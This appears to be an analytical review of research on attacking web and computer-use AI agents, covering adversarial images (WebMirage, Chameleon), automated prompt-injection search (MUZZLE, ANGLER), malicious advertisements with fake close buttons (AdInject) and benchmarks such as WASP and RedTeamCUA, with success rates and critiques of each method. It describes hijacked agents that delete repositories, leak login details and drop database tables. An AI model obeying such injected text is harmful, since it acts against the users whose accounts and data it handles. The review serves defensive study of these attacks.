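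The researchers trace how the agent's software turns the model's raw text into a browser command, using CodeQL, a program that analyses source code, to find which parts of the text end up in the command. In one agent, these are the letter that identifies the element, the type of action and any value to type. The attack then optimises only those tokens and ignores the model's reasoning.

This shortened the target from 88 tokens to 9.5 on average and raised the attack success rate from 70.4% to 91.9%. Optimising for the full answer had not converged after 1,500 passes, whereas optimising for the shorter target took 441 on average.

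### What the browser did

The tests covered 2,250 tasks, of which 1,710 used SeeAct and WebVoyager on 13 public websites for shopping, accommodation, tutoring and home services. The other 540 used agents in the VisualWebArena shop. An attack succeeded only if the browser clicked the attacker's element in a task where the agent would otherwise have chosen a different one. All the attacks that altered an image kept the change within a bound of 16/255.

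| Agent | EIA, adapted | VWA-Adv, adapted | Chameleon, adapted | WebMirage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 6.2% | 14.5% | 16.7% | 90.0% |
| WebVoyager | 5.0% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 85.4% |
| VisualWebArena, accessibility tree | 9.6% | 8.9% | 18.4% | 96.2% |
| VisualWebArena, Set-of-Marks | 4.8% | 9.3% | 16.6% | 95.8% |
| Average | 6.4% | 12.1% | 17.4% | 91.9% |

The three older attacks had different goals, so Han and colleagues adapted them to make the agent click a chosen element. They replaced EIA's false form fields with an instruction in the text attached to the attacker's listing. They kept VWA-Adv's false captions on VisualWebArena, but SeeAct and WebVoyager have no captioner, so there they tried to change the model's written reasoning instead.

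The adaptation disadvantaged Chameleon most. The researchers replaced its web address with a command to click a fixed label, which introduced the problem of changing labels, and they halved its pixel bound from 32/255 to 16/255. The 17.4% result shows that a fixed label is a poor target on a page that changes, but not how often the original Chameleon would send a browser to the attacker's site.

Most of WebMirage's lead seems to come from changing the target with the layout. The version that optimised the model's full answer but skipped the analysis of the agent's code still reached 70.4%, about four times the adapted Chameleon's rate.

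### New layouts, new wording

The 91.9% and 17.4% figures are for layouts the researchers had used during optimisation, but with new user requests. They also tested new layouts, in which the image was in a different slot or had different neighbours. The table shows the results for SeeAct, averaged over five models.

| Type of site | WebMirage, seen | WebMirage, unseen | Chameleon, seen | Chameleon, unseen | VWA-Adv, seen | VWA-Adv, unseen |
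|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 93.8% | 91.0% | 17.6% | 5.9% | 15.0% | 1.1% |
| Accommodation | 94.4% | 91.0% | 18.6% | 9.0% | 15.9% | 2.8% |
| Tutoring | 91.2% | 87.6% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 15.6% | 0.8% |
| Home services | 74.0% | 67.8% | 9.6% | 3.2% | 9.3% | 0.0% |

VWA-Adv almost stopped working on new layouts, as expected from the label problem when an attack is optimised on a single screenshot. WebMirage lost a few percentage points. The comparison is fairer to WebMirage's rivals on seen layouts, since VWA-Adv never claimed that its images would survive layout changes.

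In a separate test on shopping tasks with four suitable products, Han and colleagues varied the attacker's image's position and its neighbours independently. The ASR was 97.4% with one unfamiliar neighbour and 91.4% with three. Moving the image had a larger effect, lowering the ASR from 96.8% with no shifts to 85.6% with three. When both position and neighbours changed, the ASR averaged 80.0% at three shifts.

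Rewording the request made little difference. GPT-5.5 wrote 30 versions of each request, and the researchers ran the attack again with everything else on the page unchanged. Averaged over the shopping sites and agents in this test, the ASR fell from 94.1% to 89.8%. The new versions still asked for the same thing, so the test only covers an attacker who knows what kind of product the user wants but not how they will ask for it.

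When the attacker's item was visible but irrelevant to the request, the agents chose it only 1.8–3.0% of the time. Much like the tailored triggers discussed earlier, the attack therefore succeeds often with matching users and very rarely with everyone else. This limits its reach but may also make it harder to notice, because the agent rarely buys something unrelated to the request.

The attack also works better with larger images. On test pages with four products, the ASR was 62.8% when the attacker's image covered 2% of the screenshot, 85.3% at 5% and 97.4% at 10%. Small thumbnails may be one reason for the lower rates on the home services site. The researchers also note that users there often ask for qualities a photo can't show, such as a babysitter's experience.

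### From a click to a purchase

An agent that opens the wrong listing could still notice its mistake before buying anything. To test this, Han and colleagues ran SeeAct from the user's request to the end of the task. The agent clicked the attacker's element in 90.0% of runs and went on to complete the purchase, booking or choice of provider in 86.9%.

After the click, the agent rarely abandoned the attacker's choice. Of the 265 runs that failed after that point, 90.6% ended because of a login page, a blocking pop-up or a loading error. The agent drifted away from the attacker's choice without any such obstacle in only 25. This result is much stronger evidence of harm than a single step on a frozen page, although the tests still ensured that the agent encountered the image.

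The agent visited the real site in a browser that the researchers controlled. The browser replaced one existing picture with the attacker's version on their own machine, so they uploaded no altered images to any website. This protected real shoppers and sellers, but it also bypassed the site's moderation, its image processing and the ranking system that decides which listings appear. Image processing could matter, because compressing the images weakened the attack in the paper's tests of defences.

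WebMirage also depends on a particular agent design. Han and colleagues studied agents that choose from a list of labelled elements. They excluded agents that answer with screen coordinates, such as those in the WebInject tests.

The six models attacked in these studies are all small and open, with 4 billion to 34 billion parameters, and nearly all date from 2024 or earlier. None is from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Outsiders do not have the weights of those companies' flagship models, so an attacker would have to optimise the image on a different model, and the triggers tested rarely worked on models from unrelated families.

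## How far do attacks get without the target model's weights?

Researchers use "black-box" for any attacker who lacks the target model's weights, but some of these attackers have a surrogate model, some have query access, and some, like the AdInject advertiser, have neither. An attacker with neither has to write the trigger from general knowledge of what agents respond to and cannot test it first.

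An attacker can combine these methods. Wu and colleagues, for example, optimised images on CLIP surrogates and used GPT-4V to choose the settings. An attacker with neither a surrogate nor query access can copy a trigger that someone else developed using both.

### Images optimised on a surrogate model

Han and colleagues optimised WebMirage images on one model and tested them, unchanged, on agents running other models. The ASR in the table again counts only clicks that the browser carried out. The last column shows how much the image reduced the negative log-likelihood of the attacker's command. A lower negative log-likelihood means the model is more likely to output that command.

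| Optimised on | Tested on | Relationship | ASR | Fall in negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o | MiniCPM-V 2.5 | Same lineage | 92.5% | 90.1% |
| MiniCPM-o | MiniCPM-V 2.6 | Same lineage | 89.3% | 88.6% |
| Phi-3 Vision | Phi-3.5 Vision | Same lineage | 88.3% | 90.9% |
| CogVLM | CogAgent | Same lineage | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | VILA | Same lineage | 82.0% | 78.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | ShareGPT4V | Same lineage | 81.2% | 65.7% |
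| Phi-3 Vision | LLaVA-1.6 | Different architecture | 15% | 42.7% |
| Phi-3 Vision | LLaVA-1.5 | Different architecture | 4.5% | 31.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | OpenFlamingo | Different architecture | 23.8% | 70.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Mini-Gemini | Different architecture | 18.6% | 46.3% |

The attack success rate was 81.2–93.5% on models from the same lineage as those the images were made for, nearly as high as on the original models, but 4.5–23.8% on models with different architectures. Nearly all of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are historical.

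The images still influenced the unrelated models, but usually not enough to change the click. On OpenFlamingo, the negative log-likelihood of the attacker's command fell from 1.305 to 0.392. If that is an average per token, as in the attack's own loss function, the typical probability of each token rose from about 27% to 68%. But a higher average may not change the click, because a model can be almost certain to write "click" and still give a higher probability to the label of a rival's product.

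Zhang and colleagues found much weaker transfer with Chameleon. Images optimised on Qwen2-VL succeeded 14.11% of the time against OS-Atlas, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2-VL, and images optimised on OS-Atlas succeeded 19.17% of the time against Qwen2-VL. LLaVA-1.5 comes from a different family, and transfers to or from it succeeded 0.00% of the time.

The 14.11% and 19.17% look low partly because Chameleon was less successful even with full access to the weights. They appear to come from the NetEase Cloud Music pages, where the attack's success rate with that access was 25.93% on Qwen2-VL and 43.75% on OS-Atlas. If so, the images kept roughly half of their original success rate in both directions.

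### Why a shared lineage helps, and when it doesn't

A vision-language model resizes an image, cuts it into small patches and uses an encoder to turn these into features for its language model. A faint adversarial pattern exploits peculiarities in this process. Han and colleagues note that closely related models largely share their encoders and preprocessing, so many of these peculiarities remain after an upgrade or further training. An unrelated model may resize the image differently and extract other features, in which case the pattern has much less effect.

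However, an attack can fail to transfer even between closely related models. Aichberger and colleagues optimised one malicious image patch against three Llama 3.2 vision models together, the instruction-tuned models with 11 billion and 90 billion parameters and the pre-trained 11-billion-parameter model. After about 74,000 optimisation steps, the patch succeeded at least nine times in ten on those models, even with new requests and screenshots. It failed on the pre-trained 90-billion-parameter model, which they had left out of the optimisation. There it raised the likelihood of the malicious output only slightly, even though it worked on the instruction-tuned version of the same model.

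The attacks' goals probably explain part of the difference from WebMirage. A WebMirage image only has to make the agent choose a particular item from several that might suit the user. The malicious patch and Chameleon have to make the agent produce an exact program or web address that nothing in the user's request calls for. A pattern weakened in transfer may therefore still sway a choice between similar products but fail to produce an exact string. None of the studies tested this explanation directly.

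### Closed models and products built on open weights

None of these three transfer studies includes a closed model, so their results can't be applied directly to agents from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. They suggest that images optimised on an unrelated open model would usually fail. The CLIP attack on GPT-4o, a closed model, had an ASR of 10–19%, but it changed what a picture seemed to show instead of trying to dictate a command. Zhang and colleagues describe the differences between model families as a natural barrier to attackers who want a particular click or program, though one that does not remove the risk.

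A company that builds its agent on an open model gets less protection from keeping its own version private than it might expect. If the company has only fine-tuned the model, an attacker can download the original and use it as the surrogate. The results for Phi-3 Vision and Phi-3.5 Vision suggest that moving to the next version may not help much either. The attacker must know or guess which open model the product uses, but the malicious patch that worked on three Llama models shows that one image can cover several guesses, although it takes longer to optimise.

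### MUZZLE

Query access lets an attacker improve a trigger by trying it on the target. In MUZZLE, which Syros and colleagues first posted in February 2026, the attacker runs a web agent on their own computer and records the traffic between the agent and its model. They need these recordings only while developing the attack. To deploy it, they need only an ordinary account that can post a comment, reply or listing.

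MUZZLE automates the search with a group of language models, running on GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, in three stages:

1. The agent performs the user's task on a clean site. MUZZLE records what it reads and does, and ranks the places where an outsider could add text by how visible they are to the agent, how much access they require and how much text they hold. It also gives the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary task, to learn which steps achieve it.
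2. MUZZLE puts a placeholder in the best position and runs the agent again to see where the placeholder appears in the model's input. It then replaces the placeholder with different texts and sends each version to the model as a single request, which is cheaper than a full run.
3. The agent repeats the user's task with the most promising text in place. If the attack fails because the model never read the text, MUZZLE tries another position. If the model read the text but ignored it, MUZZLE rewrites it.

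The tests used copies of a code-hosting service, a forum, a classifieds site and a database tool in a closed environment. The attacker's goals included deleting a repository, stealing login details and removing a competitor's listing. Syros and colleagues ran five searches for each combination of goal, agent and model. The table shows how many searches got the agent to adopt the attacker's goal, and how many also got it to achieve that goal.

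| Agent and model | Sites | Searches | Agent took up the goal | Agent achieved the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserUse, GPT-4o | All four | 55 | 43 | 18 |
| BrowserUse, GPT-4.1 | Forum | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| BrowserUse, Qwen3-VL-32B | Forum | 15 | 9 | 9 |
| Agent-E, GPT-4o | Code hosting | 15 | 9 | 7 |

The paper's headline figure of 44 attacks is the total of the last column. It is the number of successful searches out of 100, and several of these had the same goal on the same site.

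GPT-4o (2024) often began to carry out the attacker's goal and then returned to the user's task, especially when the next step was irreversible. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-32B (both 2025) never returned to the user's task once they had started on the attacker's goal. The agent's design also affected the outcome. In Agent-E, one component plans the task and another operates the browser and reports back only whether each step succeeded, so the planner couldn't detect that the browser component was pursuing the attacker's goal.

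In three of the searches, text on one site led the agent to do damage on another. For example, a reply to a classified advertisement caused the agent to log in to the company database with the user's stored login details and delete a table of orders. None of the agents had a dedicated defence against prompt injection.

Syros and colleagues also report an ASR of 86.7%, compared with 20% for a fixed template from an earlier benchmark, WASP. Each rate comes from 30 runs, ten on each of three sites. But the researchers chose goals that MUZZLE had already achieved, so 86.7% measures how reliably a successful trigger works when reused, not how often a search succeeds. The reuse rate is still relevant because an attacker would discard the failures too. Choosing goals this way also exaggerates the value of feedback in the comparison with WASP. MUZZLE had access to the user's task throughout, whereas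 someone posting a comment for strangers' agents to find would have to guess it.

### ANGLER

*ANGLER*, from October 2026, covers more kinds of attack and newer models. Its automated attacker is also called ANGLER, and its benchmark, REEF, contains 8,316 test cases on nine simulated websites, including imitations of GitHub, Walmart and YouTube. The evaluation uses 100 runs for each combination of website and model, or 7,200 across eight models, and doesn't cover every test case.

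After each run, scripts check the state of the website and report to the attacker whether the agent achieved the malicious goal. They also identify near misses, in which the agent did what the attacker wanted but the effect was gone by the end of the run. ANGLER first tries a range of tasks and attack types, then uses a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, to revise earlier attempts. It changes the trigger's placement if the agent never saw it, its wording or appearance if the agent saw it but did not respond, and the later instructions if the agent responded but did not finish. A statistical model then picks the most promising revision for the next run.

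The average attack success rate (ASR) was 20.36%, compared with 15.24% for an attacker that picked valid attacks at random and ignored the results. An attack counted as a success only if its effect was still present when the agent stopped. Both averages include direct prompt injection, in which the attacker adds text to the user's request. The table separates it from the four kinds of environment injection.

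| Model | Direct prompt injection | Ordinary page content | Pop-up | Warning banner | Advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 38.9% | 42.3% | 39.3% | 29.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.5% | 9.8% | 14.0% | 24.5% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | 35.5% | 0.0% | 8.0% | 9.1% | 1.7% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 15.4% | 15.4% | 8.4% | 7.4% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 23.6% | 6.3% | 18.6% | 13.2% | 14.1% |
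| GLM-5V-Turbo | 38.8% | 29.6% | 37.9% | 37.4% | 38.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39.8% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Environment injection almost never worked on GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5, so nearly all successful attacks on these two relied on altering the user's request. GLM-5V-Turbo, also from 2026, was less resistant, so newer models are not always this hard to attack. All eight models ran in the same research agent, which reads a screenshot and the accessibility tree, so the rates may differ in the companies' own products.

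These rates count every run in the search, including early failures, so they are not comparable with MUZZLE's 86.7%, which covers only the reuse of attacks that had worked. An attacker who found one reliable trigger among 100 attempts could keep using it, and the average would not show this.

The benefit of feedback also looks less certain for some models than for others. On GPT-4o, feedback raised the average ASR from 25.4% to 41.2%. On Qwen3-VL, the reported rise was from 11.6% to 14.6%, but ANGLER scored 14.6%, 12.1% and 11.0% in three runs of the full evaluation, and the lowest of these is below the random attacker's score. When the researchers removed parts of ANGLER one at a time, the rates were 10.3–12.0%, which they compared with 14.6%, the best of the three runs. These differences are too close to the normal variation between runs to show how much each part contributes.

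### What an outsider would have to pay for feedback

Time is unlikely to stop an attacker. One successful MUZZLE search took about 15 minutes. An ANGLER run took an average of 219 seconds with GPT-6.1 Sol and 138 seconds with Claude Sonnet 5.5. At those speeds, 100 runs on one website would take about six hours with GPT-6.1 Sol and about four with Claude Sonnet 5.5, not counting time to write new triggers.

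The recordings MUZZLE needs are much easier to get for some agents than for others. BrowserUse and Agent-E are open source, so anyone can install them, pay for access to a model and record their own traffic. Syros and colleagues argue that the same approach works for proprietary agents, because their requests also travel over a network. That is plausible if the agent runs on the attacker's computer. If it runs on the provider's servers, as OpenAI's Operator does, the attacker has no obvious way to see the traffic between the agent and its model.

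An attacker could still subscribe to such a service, send the agent to a test page and watch what it does. They would see whether the attack succeeded, but if it failed, they often couldn't tell whether the model had missed the trigger or had read it and ignored it. MUZZLE and ANGLER both use this distinction to decide what to change next. Without it, the attacker would have to guess at new positions and wordings, testing each with a full run.

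Both systems also practise on sites that the researchers can reset after every attempt. An outsider would have to build a realistic copy of the target site or experiment on the live one, where moderators might notice. With a copy, they could check the outcome as easily as the researchers did, because they would control the test account and the site's records.

An attacker who can't run the agent has to learn from visits by other people's agents. They would notice a message sent to them or a visit to their own page, but not a setting changed in someone else's account. They also wouldn't know how many agents had seen the trigger and ignored it. If one trigger succeeds on 2% of agents and another on 4%, the attacker could expect two and four successes after 100 agents had seen each, a difference that could easily be chance. With so little feedback, ANGLER's method of gradual improvement would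 be very slow.

### Do gradients help with text?

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) compares attacks that use a model's weights with attacks that only query the model. It tests tool-using agents in AgentDojo, an environment that covers office work, banking, travel and team chat. These agents call software functions to read an email or make a payment, rather than looking at screens or clicking on web pages. The attacks' success rates therefore don't carry over to GUI agents, but the comparison between methods is still informative because both kinds of agent read text written by outsiders.

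The researchers tested 80 pairs, each combining a user's task with an attacker's goal. The white-box method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), places adjustable text before and after a fixed statement of the attacker's goal. It uses gradients to find word fragments that might make the desired answer more likely, tests some of them and keeps the best. The black-box method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), has a language model write several versions of the injected text. A second model scores the agent's responses from 1 to 10, and the first model uses the scores and responses to revise the most promising versions. TAP extends PAIR, the method on which MUZZLE bases its text generation.

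On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, TAP had an attack success rate of 45.2%, compared with 24.1% for GCG. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the state of the environment showed that the agent had carried out the attacker's action. They attribute GCG's lower rate to unstable optimisation when it has a reasonable amount of computing power.

Part of the difficulty is that text can't change gradually. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but has to replace a word fragment with a different one, and the gradient gives only a rough estimate of the effect. The new text may also split into different fragments once it is inside an email, so the researchers had to reject replacements that would split differently. They also used GCG to target a sentence in which the agent agrees to the attacker's goal, because targeting the exact function call worked less well, but an agent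 can produce that sentence without completing the action.

The comparison shows that gradients were not the best way to write these injections, but it does not isolate the value of the weights. GPT-5 wrote TAP's injections in these tests, so a very capable model was attacking a small one. Weaker models wrote less effective injections, and some safety-trained models refused to write them. An attacker who has the weights can also use TAP on the model, so having them is never a disadvantage.

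TAP succeeded in only about 5% of attempts against GPT-5, though at least one of four independent attempts succeeded for 30% of the task pairs. GCG's injections, optimised on the small open models, did not transfer to GPT-5. AdvAgent's texts also lost most of their success when moved between models, so surrogates can be as unreliable for text as for images. The AgentDojo attacks carried over well to new user tasks on the same model. A text attacker may therefore gain more from querying the target than from knowing the user's exact request or having a different model's weights.

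Image attacks still work much better with the target model's weights. WebMirage controlled about nine in ten clicks when it had the weights of the agent's own model, but fewer than one in four when it had only an unrelated model.

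## What can an advertiser or an ordinary user place on someone else's site?

An attacker with no access to the model's weights and no control over a website can still buy an advertisement on it, write a post or send a message, but the site limits what these can contain. An advertiser gets a slot for text, a picture and a link. A forum user gets a text box, but can't open a pop-up or edit other people's posts. Many more people have this kind of access than can edit a page's HTML.

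### AdInject's false close button

Wang and colleagues designed AdInject for an attacker who can buy an advertisement but can't interact with the agent and doesn't know the user's request. The same advertisement therefore has to work on every agent that encounters it. The advertisement can't include code, so clicking it can open another page but can't do anything on the current one.

The text-only advertisement poses as an urgent notice, claims that an advertisement is blocking content the agent needs for its task, and offers a link that supposedly closes it. On a real site, the link would lead to a page the attacker chose. A person would probably find the notice suspicious, but Wang and colleagues assume that nobody is watching the agent.

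They tested the advertisement on 72 VisualWebArena tasks and 43 OSWorld browser tasks, running each task three times. Of the OSWorld tasks, 17 concern the browser itself, such as clearing its history, and 26 concern websites. The table shows the share of tasks in which the agent clicked the advertisement. The OSWorld ranges cover agents with different inputs, except UI-TARS, which used only screenshots.

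| Model | VisualWebArena, accessibility tree | VisualWebArena, tree and screenshot | VisualWebArena, Set-of-Marks | OSWorld, browser tasks | OSWorld, website tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 94% | 94% | 80–86% | 78–96% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38% | 67% | 53% | 47–67% | 36–45% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 67% | 40% | 67–84% | 41–44% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 22% | 24% |

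GPT-4o usually clicked the advertisement within the first two steps. A GPT-4o agent that explores several possible sequences of actions before choosing one followed the advertisement on 76% of the paths it explored. UI-TARS, a small model trained for GUI work, was the most resistant. Wang and colleagues suggest that it keeps to its task better. This is consistent with its results without an attack, when it completed 12–18% of the OSWorld tasks, compared with 5–10% for GPT-4o.

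All these models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so the rates are historical. The ANGLER tests showed that some models from 2026 resist advertisements while others are still misled by them, though those tests used different advertisements and a stricter definition of success.

The attack rarely stopped agents from finishing the user's task. GPT-4o with the tree and a screenshot completed 45% of VisualWebArena tasks without the advertisement and 46% with it. But this is weak evidence that a real attack would be harmless, because the test advertisement closed when clicked instead of sending the agent to the attacker's site.

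### Guessing what visitors want

An optional version of AdInject adapts the advertisement to the site. GPT-4o receives a screenshot and the accessibility tree of the site's homepage, and lists the ten tasks visitors are most likely to have. Wang and colleagues chose the homepage because its menus and navigation bars show much of what a site offers. A second prompt tells GPT-4o to work these tasks into the advertisement. On a classifieds site, for example, the new text mentions searching the listings, contacting sellers and posting an advertisement.

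An attacker who mentions several common tasks instead of one is more likely to include something close to the user's real request. The table shows the effect on VisualWebArena.

| Model and input | Standard advertisement | With guessed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tree | 37.92% | 63.89% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tree and screenshot | 66.67% | 77.32% |
| GPT-4o, tree | 73.15% | 79.17% |
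| GPT-4o, tree and screenshot | 93.51% | 94.90% |

The gain was largest where the standard advertisement worked least well. The guesses may not account for all of it, because the second prompt also specifies a commanding tone, and in the paper's example the new text adds a paragraph to the original notice and repeats the instruction to click. A fairer comparison would use an advertisement of the same length and tone that mentions tasks from an unrelated site.

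### Which wording worked

Wang and colleagues compared their advertisement with four others on VisualWebArena. Two of the four, the fake virus alert and the guess at the user's request, were based on designs from the 2024 pop-up study. The agents received the accessibility tree and a screenshot.

| Advertisement | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coffee advertisement | 0.00% | 0.00% |
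| Order to discard all earlier instructions | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Fake virus alert | 20.83% | 1.39% |
| Guess at the user's request | 4.17% | 3.24% |
| AdInject | 93.51% | 66.67% |

Telling the agents that a click would help with their task usually worked, while ordering them to abandon the task never did. Wang and colleagues conclude that an advertisement succeeds by making the click look necessary. They also take the coffee advertisement's score of zero as proof that the agents weren't clicking advertisements on their own.

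The coffee advertisement doesn't settle that question, because its button invited the agent to learn more about the coffee. An agent that never follows offers might still routinely dismiss pop-ups, as most people do. A better control would have been an ordinary pop-up with a genuine close button. If agents clicked that button nearly as often as AdInject's, much of the attack's success would come from exploiting their sensible habit of closing pop-ups. The attack would still be dangerous, but the remedy might be to teach agents to recognise false close buttons, since telling them to stay on task would not change that habit.

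### Size and style

In the main tests, the advertisement was a pop-up that covered about 8% of the screen. The researchers also tried other sizes and styles on VisualWebArena, using an agent that read Set-of-Marks screenshots.

| Version | Clicked |
|---|---|
| Pop-up, 4% of the screen | 37.96% |
| Pop-up, 8% of the screen (default) | 93.99% |
| Pop-up, 12% of the screen | 94.44% |
| Banner, default size | 77.32% |
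| Sidebar, default size | 81.01% |

Halving the area cut the rate by more than half and raised the average number of steps before the agent clicked from 1.75 to 8.5. The wording and proportions stayed the same, so the text shrank too and may have been harder for the agent to read. Halving the pop-up in the 2024 study made little difference, but that pop-up contained only a few words. An advertiser who can only get a small slot might therefore do better with a shorter message.

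The banner result is the most relevant to ordinary advertising because it doesn't depend on a pop-up. The sidebar figure of 81.01% is harder to interpret because it averages results for sidebars and for the pop-ups that the software showed on sites without a sidebar.

### How realistic is AdInject?

AdInject's limits on content are realistic, and its advertisement formats came from examples published by Google AdSense, a service that places advertisements on websites. The delivery was unrealistic because a mock server used Chrome's remote-control interface to make the browser run a script on every new page, and the script built the advertisement there. No advertising network had to accept the advertisement, sell a slot for it or decide which visitors would see it.

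Ad review might be the biggest obstacle. Wang and colleagues argue that platforms police malicious advertisements fairly leniently because of business interests. The earlier research they cite suggests that some malicious advertisements get through, but not that theirs would. An advertisement that poses as a critical notice and has a fake close button is an obvious candidate for rejection, because it could also deceive people.

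The default format also favoured the attacker. Advertisers can't normally choose to cover part of the page, because the site and its advertising network control the available formats. Every test also included the advertisement, whereas a real advertiser competes for space and may never reach a particular agent.

The attacker also needs further steps after the click to steal data or cause an unwanted purchase. Wang and colleagues plausibly expect these steps to be simpler because the attacker would control everything on the next page, but their expectation is untested.

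### Magnetic ads

An advertiser could try to avoid rejection by making the advertisement look ordinary. Navot's *Magnetic Ads* tests this idea on the part of an agent that locates buttons in a screenshot. The manuscript is a project for a deep learning course at the University of Washington and lists no journal or conference, so it is better treated as a student's proof of concept than as peer-reviewed work.

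Navot's first attack puts a fake button in the advertisement. The attacker has to guess which button an agent will look for, but does not need the model's weights. Navot asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Molmo, an open model, where to click to get a deal. With fewer than five queries to each model, Navot produced an advertisement that fooled it in all three trials. This shows that the attack is possible, but three trials are too few to estimate how often it would work. These advertisements are also visibly deceptive, so they face the same risk of rejection as AdInject's.

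The second attack, which requires white-box access, changes the pixels of a genuine advertisement so slightly that people are unlikely to notice. Navot used a small object detection model, YOLOv8 Nano, fine-tuned on about 60 screenshots to detect the search bar and three kinds of shopping button on Amazon, Best Buy and Slickdeals. The attack labels the advertisement as containing these elements, computes gradients through the model and adjusts only the advertisement's pixels. When each pixel value could change by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the 16/255 common in other studies, the model detected the elements in the advertisement with a confidence above 0.6 after 150 passes. With a limit of about 0.02, which left almost no visible trace, this took about 600 passes.

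Navot reports that the altered advertisements also worked on other pages and in other positions, but gives no success rates. They stopped working when the screen resolution changed, and Navot expects that small changes in how the model's input is prepared would do the same. An advertising network that resizes or compresses pictures might therefore disable them by accident. Navot tested the attack on a detector alone, not a complete agent, so nothing was clicked in a browser.

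Many models can read the text in AdInject's advertisement, but a reviewer can read it too and might reject it. Navot's hidden pattern would probably pass review, but the attacker needs the right model's weights and the right screen resolution.

Navot also points out that many advertisements are separate pages embedded in the host site, whereas AdInject's script wrote its advertisement directly into the host page. Agents may not read embedded pages the same way as the page around them, so AdInject's results for agents that use only the accessibility tree may not carry over to real advertising slots.

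### Attackers with an ordinary account

Ordinary users can post content on a site without buying ad space. The *WASP* benchmark (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov et al., NeurIPS 2025) tests attackers with ordinary accounts on copies of GitLab and Reddit. On GitLab, where programmers share code and report problems, they can open an issue or write a comment. On Reddit, they can publish a post or a comment. They can't change either site's layout, create pop-ups or edit other users' comments.

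The benchmark has 21 attacker goals, all achievable on the two sites. On GitLab, the attacker might want the agent to delete the user's project, add the attacker as an owner or reveal an access token. Goals on Reddit include changing the account's email address and sending a scam message. The user's own requests are simple, such as adding a thumbs-up to an issue. Each test sends the agent straight to the page with the attacker's text, which tells the agent that it must first visit another page and do something there. In one version the text names the user's actual goal, and in a weaker version it refers only to the agent's task.

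*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) imposes a similar limit, but its agents operate a whole computer. The attacker may write only in forum comments, chat messages or shared files, where the site already accepts text from users. Liao also led the 2024 EIA study, which *RedTeamCUA* lists among those that gave attackers unrealistic control over web pages.

The users in this benchmark want help installing software, changing system settings or setting up a project, and the agent must look up instructions online. The attacker doesn't know the user's request but can anticipate it from the page's topic. On a forum page about installing a program, for example, the attacker mixes a harmful command with genuine installation steps. The benchmark combines 9 user tasks with 24 attacker goals and 4 variations in wording, for 864 tests. The attacker's goals include leaking a file, deleting data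 and stopping a system service.

These tests are difficult for the agent because the user has told it to follow advice it finds on the page. They also include only users whose task matches the attacker's text. Among these users, those who gave more specific instructions were less vulnerable.

*VPI-Bench* tests agents on copies of five services: Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, an email site and a messaging site. Its 306 tests put visible instructions on the screen, and its attacker knows neither the user's request nor how the agent works. The paper says attackers could place these instructions in legitimate content, such as their own shop pages or emails. That is convincing for the email and messaging sites, where anyone with the address can write to the user. But on the other three sites, which account for about 77% of the tests, the instructions appear in pop-up advertisements. A seller or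 someone commenting on a news story can't normally create a pop-up, so the attacker in most of these tests has more power than an ordinary user.

The highest deception rates in the paper, from 2025, are 100% for agents confined to a browser and 51% for agents that control a computer, each on certain sites. Three language models judged each run by majority vote, whereas most of the RedTeamCUA success rates come from scripts that check the state of the computer. Agents were more likely to adopt an injected task if it resembled the user's task, but whether they encountered it early or late made little difference.

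### Starting the attacker's task and finishing it

Agents often began the attacker's task without completing it. The table shows both rates for the two benchmarks that limit attackers to ordinary text. In both benchmarks, the agent either started on the page with the attacker's text or was sent straight to that page.

| Study | Agent or model | Began the attacker's task | Completed it |
|---|---|---|---|
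| Evtimov and colleagues | OpenAI o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% |
| Evtimov and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.2% | 2.4% |
| Evtimov and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.0% | 3.6% |
| Evtimov and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 33.3% | 2.4% |
| Evtimov and colleagues | GPT-4o | 22.6% | 1.2% |
| Liao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 92.5% | 66.2% |
| Liao and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 64.4% | 42.9% |
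| Liao and colleagues | Operator, user approves everything | 47.8% | 30.9% |
| Liao and colleagues | Operator, user stops attacks when asked | 14.1% | 7.6% |

All these models date from 2024 or early 2025. Evtimov and colleagues attribute the low completion rates to the agents' limited abilities. To add a new project owner, for example, an agent has to find the right page, fill in the form and keep track of its goal. Both groups of researchers warn that more capable agents could therefore be more dangerous unless their defences also improve.

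The RedTeamCUA results support that explanation. GPT-4o tried to leak the user's files in 88% of the relevant forum tests but never succeeded, because a leak required it to find a file, copy its contents and publish them. It completed 90% of the forum attacks on the integrity of the user's data, many of which require only a simple action such as deleting a file.

Completion rates are higher in RedTeamCUA partly because of how it counts. The researchers ran each test three times and counted the attack as successful if any run succeeded. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 42.9% is therefore an upper limit on the success rate of a single run. If the three runs were independent and every test were equally difficult, the single-run rate $p$ would satisfy

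$$1-(1-p)^3 = 0.429$$

which gives a rate of about 17%. The true figure probably lies between 17% and 42.9%, because some tests are easier to attack than others.

Attacks succeeded more often through chat messages than through forum comments or shared files. Liao and colleagues suggest that agents trust a direct message more than a public comment, and that sending a file looks more natural in a chat.

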